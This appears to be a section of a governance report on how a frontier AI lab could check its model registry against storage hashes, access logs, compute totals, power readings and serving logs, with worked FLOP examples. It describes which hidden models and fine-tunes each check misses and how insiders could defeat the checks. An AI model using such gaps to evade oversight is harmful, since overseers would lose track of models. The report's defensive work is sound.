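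The lab could use F as a teacher without training it further, because a pretraining checkpoint already supplies the probabilities that classical distillation needs. Running a trillion-parameter F over the 15 trillion tokens used to train D would take 3×10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much as training D, so the lab would probably use F on only part of the data. Running it over one trillion tokens would take 2×10^24 FLOP. Some of the student's abilities would then come from a model that the lab regarded as a failed experiment, and the lab could list F as a teacher in the student's entry only if F had its own entry.

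The lab could avoid these problems by deleting F, but it would lose any evidence in the weights and could no longer resume a run that had used 1.2×10^26 FLOP. It would also need to find every copy. An engineer might, for example, have left one behind after moving the checkpoint to another folder for a weekend experiment.

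## Checking the registry against storage and compute records

The example lab can't delete F, the run it stopped early, without finding every copy, and a list of models does not show where the copies are. Under Appendix 4.2 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, a company that signs the Code is expected to protect unreleased weights partly by keeping "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations" that hold them. Read literally, this covers A's 200 checkpoints and F as well as finished models. It presumably covers C too, since customers can use C but cannot download its weights.

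If staff fill in the registry of models by hand, insiders with a private model would leave it out. But they can't keep and use the model without storing its weights in a file, opening that file, and running the model on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Each step can leave a record that the model's owner did not write. An overseer with those records would not have to rely on the lab to point out the right models, which METR had to do in early 2026.

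### Copies, files and models

C may have one registry entry but be stored on servers in a dozen data centres, so a list of copies would have at least a dozen lines for it. A single line in a list of locations might also refer to a storage system that holds fifty models. The Code calls for the lab to list the devices and locations, but not explicitly to name the weights at each one. A lab could therefore have a complete list of locations and still hold a model that isn't in the registry.

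Cryptographic hashes can link the files in a lab's storage to the entries in its registry. A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can in practice construct a different file that gives it too. If the lab records a hash for every set of weights in the registry, software can scan its storage, calculate the hash of each weight file and look it up. A match means the file is an exact copy of registered weights. If there is no match, somebody has to explain what the file is. If a registered hash matches no file in the scan, either the weights are gone or the scan did not reach them.

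Calculating the hashes takes little compute. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing one 14-terabyte training checkpoint takes about two hours, so 100 machines could hash all 200 of A's checkpoints in under four. An even simpler approach would be for the training software to calculate each hash as it saves the file, with the scans used as a check.

A hash identifies an exact file, though, and one model can exist as many different files. C's quantised copy has a different hash from C, even if the two give nearly identical answers. Training for one more step or saving the same weights in another file format also produces a new hash. The hashes of A's 200 checkpoints don't resemble one another, so the registry has to record that the checkpoints came from one run. Under the bank test, the example lab would have six entries with 206 hashes attached, and each hash would have its own list of locations.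 Somebody still has to decide whether each new hash belongs to an existing entry or needs a new one. If nobody can explain the file, an investigator can compare its weights with those of known models to look for related ones.

The hash's sensitivity to small changes will produce many harmless mismatches, but it also prevents anyone from altering registered weights without changing the hash. The scan should include the small add-on files that low-rank adaptation produces, because a base model can behave like a different model when an add-on is applied.

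### Fewer copies and a log of every access

Scanning is easier if there are few places to scan. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and describes five levels of security and the measures each would probably need. At Level 2, a lab keeps weights off laptops and stores all copies on a limited number of servers that it controls and monitors. RAND calls this centralisation a prerequisite for many other controls. The lab also has to prevent stray copies or regularly search its network for them.

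RAND's advice on access records gets stricter with each level. At Level 1, the lab logs which account opened the weights and when. At Level 2, it keeps the log in a system that accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit old ones, and Level 4 adds hardware protection for the log. Level 3, unlike Level 2, is meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a lab at Level 2. At Level 3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights, and no more than 20 people are able to make one.

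Access logs and storage scans could expose a hidden fine-tune, even one that took very little compute. Anyone making an unlisted version of model A has to load A's weights and save the result if they want to keep it. The access log shows which account opened the weights and when, and the next storage scan detects an unfamiliar file. If the registry has no new entry, an auditor can ask the account's owner what they did that day.

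The practical difficulty is the number of log entries. If 100 researchers each open a set of weights five times a day, the log gains 45,000 lines in 90 days, nearly all of them routine. Software would have to link each access to a job, each job to the files it saved, and each file to a registry entry, so that people review only the records it can't link. RAND wrote its advice to prevent theft, so the searches it recommends are for copies of weights the lab already knows about. A registry check also has to look for unfamiliar weights.

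Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND acknowledges that much popular software for debugging and interpretability research needs full access to the weights, which Level 3 would normally not allow. For the registry, how many people have access matters less than whether every access goes through a system that logs it.

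How long the lab keeps its logs also matters. Under Appendix 4.3 of Samwald and colleagues, companies check at least every six months which people and programs have permission to access unreleased weights. If an auditor came on that schedule and the lab kept its access logs for only 30 days, the auditor would have no logs for five of the six months.

### Adding up the computing

Training also uses accelerators, and a lab knows how many it has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets somebody verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the FLOP in all the verified jobs must add up to the data centres' total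 capacity. Both proposals are mainly about agreements between countries, but a lab's board could do the same calculation.

Suppose the example lab has 100,000 accelerators that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure that Shavit (2023) uses for Nvidia's H100 chip in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Training rarely gets the full speed out of a chip, so assume 40%. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, and the lab's capacity for the quarter is

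100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8×10^6) ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

| Artifact | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the quarter | Time on all 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the main pretraining run | 3×10^26 | 96% | 87 days |
| F, the run stopped early | 1.2×10^26 | 39% | 35 days |
| E, further training only | 10^25 | 3% | 2.9 days |
| D, including the text C wrote for it | 6.7×10^24 | 2% | 1.9 days |
| B, further training only | 10^23 | 0.03% | 42 minutes |

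If F had no entry, 39% of the lab's capacity would be unaccounted for, which any auditor would notice. The gap from omitting B would be only 0.03%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the total. For example, if the chips ran at 42% of full speed instead of the assumed 40%, the lab's capacity would be about 1.6×10^25 FLOP higher, more than all of E's further training.

Counting chip-hours avoids having to guess the speed, but B is still too small to detect from the total. The lab has 216 million chip-hours in the quarter, and B needs about 69,000. Even if the lab could account for 99.9% of its chip-hours, the rest would be enough to make B three times. Compute totals can therefore reveal a hidden pretraining run but not a hidden fine-tune, which the lab has to find through storage and access records.

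The total is also useful only if its categories are specific enough, because trials can take up most of a lab's computing time, as they did for Olmo 3. If the example lab recorded half its computing time for the quarter as "experiments" with no further detail, that category would be large enough to contain F. The lab could instead list each job above 10^23 FLOP, counting connected jobs as one. There could be at most about 3,100 of these in a quarter, which software could handle and people could probably manage too.

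Labs that rent accelerators have an outside check on their total compute use, because the supplier's invoices list the chip-hours they paid for. Insiders who control the lab's own logs are unlikely to control the invoices.

### Checking that a job was what its label says

An auditor may also doubt the job descriptions. Shavit proposes a way to check them without trusting the developer. At random moments, each chip would save the portion of the model's weights it holds in memory and log a hash of it. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the training data in order, the settings and the intermediate checkpoints. An inspector would then pick chips at random, read the logged hashes, and ask the developer for the transcript that matches each one.

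To test a transcript, the inspector re-runs a few short segments of the training, starting from one saved checkpoint and seeing whether the result is close to the next. It will not be identical, because small hardware effects make two runs of the same training drift apart. Comparing hashes would therefore be useless here. The inspector instead measures the distance between the saved weights, W, and the re-run weights, W′, and accepts the segment if

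‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for this drift. For A, with 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running a single interval would take 1.5×10^24 FLOP, 15 times as much as the further training that turned A into B. The lab would have to save some pairs of checkpoints much closer together to make such checks affordable.

Shavit also calculates how many chips to inspect. Suppose a run takes up a share x of the lab's capacity for a month, and each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that a given chip logs at least one in 30 days is 95%, so an inspector who examines n chips finds evidence of the run with probability

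1 − (1 − 0.95x)^n.

Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed. At that speed, F would take up 46% of a month on the example lab's 100,000 accelerators, and four inspections that month would give a 90% chance of finding it. B would take up 0.04%, so the inspector would need to examine about 6,300 chips for the same chance.

Shavit acknowledges that the design does not cover small-scale training or fine-tuning of existing models, and that it cannot track copies of the weights after a run ends. There was also no provably reliable way to tell a genuine transcript from a fake. Two years later, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) still listed better tests for fakes among the open problems. Their proposals cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They thought that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready sooner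 than most of the technical methods.

Power use is a record that does not depend on the lab's software. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a detection method on simulated data-centre power data. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and at least 87% over a full day against the most effective disguise they tried. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current in one real chip. A model trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged nearly all the training, but it could fail without warning if those recordings were untrustworthy.

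Power readings can suggest that some training took place, but they can't show which model was trained. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a meter alone cannot even confirm that the declared work ran, and that confirming this requires re-running the work or a similar check. A lab's own auditors can usually read the job logs, so they would need meters mainly if they distrusted the people who run the logging software.

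### Checking what is running

The software that runs finished models can log the hash of the weights it loads, which machines it uses and when. Shavit considers this case comparatively simple, because the snapshots that identify a model in training would also identify one that is answering requests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes verifiable receipts for such work, which could show that the model in use had passed a required test or had particular safeguards.

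This log would show weights in use that have no registry entry. It would also show extra copies of registered weights running without permission, as in the rogue deployments that concerned METR. A lab could also have the software refuse to load any weights without an entry. This would annoy researchers who want to try a checkpoint for ten minutes, unless the software could create a provisional entry on the spot.

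| Record | Omission it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage scan with hashes | Weights with no entry, or a copy nobody listed | A leftover copy of F |
| Access log | A variant that somebody made from registered weights | B, if nobody had entered it |
| List of jobs | Training that led to no entry | The further training behind E |
| Compute total | A large pretraining run | F, while it was running |
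| Snapshots and re-run segments | A run whose recorded history is wrong | A, if its entry described different training data |
| Log of running models | Weights in use with no entry, or an unauthorised extra copy | E, if staff used it without registering it |

The benefit of several records depends on different people controlling them. Suppose four of these checks each have a 50% chance of exposing an unlisted version of A. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 94%. But if an administrator who is helping to hide the model can switch off all four, they are little better than no checks.

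### Who can change an entry

Software should open an entry whenever a large run starts or an unfamiliar hash appears, and the model's owner should add the purpose and other details. Nobody should be able to delete an entry, and a correction should appear as a new line beside the old one. It would also help if the people who train models did not administer the logs.

The lab can seal the registry with the same kind of hash it uses to identify weights. Each night, software hashes the whole registry together with the previous night's hash and sends the result to someone outside the company, who can learn nothing about the models from it. If anyone rewrote a March entry in June, the recalculated hashes from March onwards would no longer match the outsider's copies. Shavit suggests a similar step for training runs, in which the developer logs a hash of the planned data and settings before starting,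 so it can later prove that the plan came first. Sealing the registry doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was first recorded.

Someone also has to compare the records and investigate any mismatches. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes a team that reports directly to the board and, in principle, has unrestricted access to company information. Checking a registry would be part of what the paper calls system-level audit, which covers access controls, logging and the protection of weights. According to the paper, the results of such audits should stay valid for longer than tests of a model's behaviour, because logging systems change more slowly than models. Ordinary IT auditors also have most of the skills needed, since they can notice that E has no entry without knowing how dangerous it is.

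The paper, published in December 2025, found little evidence that assurance at frontier labs extended beyond specific technical claims to organisation-wide controls. Some labs may check their registries against their storage and compute records without saying so publicly, but outsiders have no particular reason to assume they do.

The paper's options include an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, and schedules that range from yearly reviews to continuous auditing. For a registry, software could match the records continuously, and auditors could investigate whatever it fails to match. The main weakness is the auditors' independence, which the paper notes may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. If the chief executive helped hide a model and also dominated the board, an audit team reporting to that board might make little progress. The people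 hiding the model would still be unable to alter the nightly hashes or the chip supplier's invoices.

### The list as a target

A full list of models would help a spy choose what to steal, and adding locations and access lists would also show where to find the weights and which employees to approach.

Recording where the weights are stored reveals little to a thief if the lab follows RAND's advice and keeps them in a few heavily guarded places. Copies elsewhere are the bigger danger, because a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, and the lab cannot guard or delete a copy it does not know about.

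Details of how the lab made each model are harder to protect than the model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to techniques and design know-how. A lab can gather weights onto secure servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and it can leak in a conversation. It is valuable because better techniques halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A registry that recorded every data mixture and teacher model would put much of this knowledge in one place.

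Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which reduces the number of people who know everything. A lab could keep separate lists for models, copies and training details that share only hashes. Storage staff would then see hashes and locations, but not what each model can do or how the lab trained it.

Restricting access to these records too tightly would help the people the registry is supposed to catch, because a small group can hide a project more easily when nobody else expects to see all the records. Giving one person access to everything is also risky, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power if nobody restrains it. A reasonable compromise would be to let two people from different parts of the company join the lists, and to log every time they do. For outside evaluators, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access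 to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each role needs, and a record of which files people open. The same precautions would suit auditors. Most of their search for missing models requires only hashes, locations and chip-hours, and they would need training details only for a file or job that nobody could explain.
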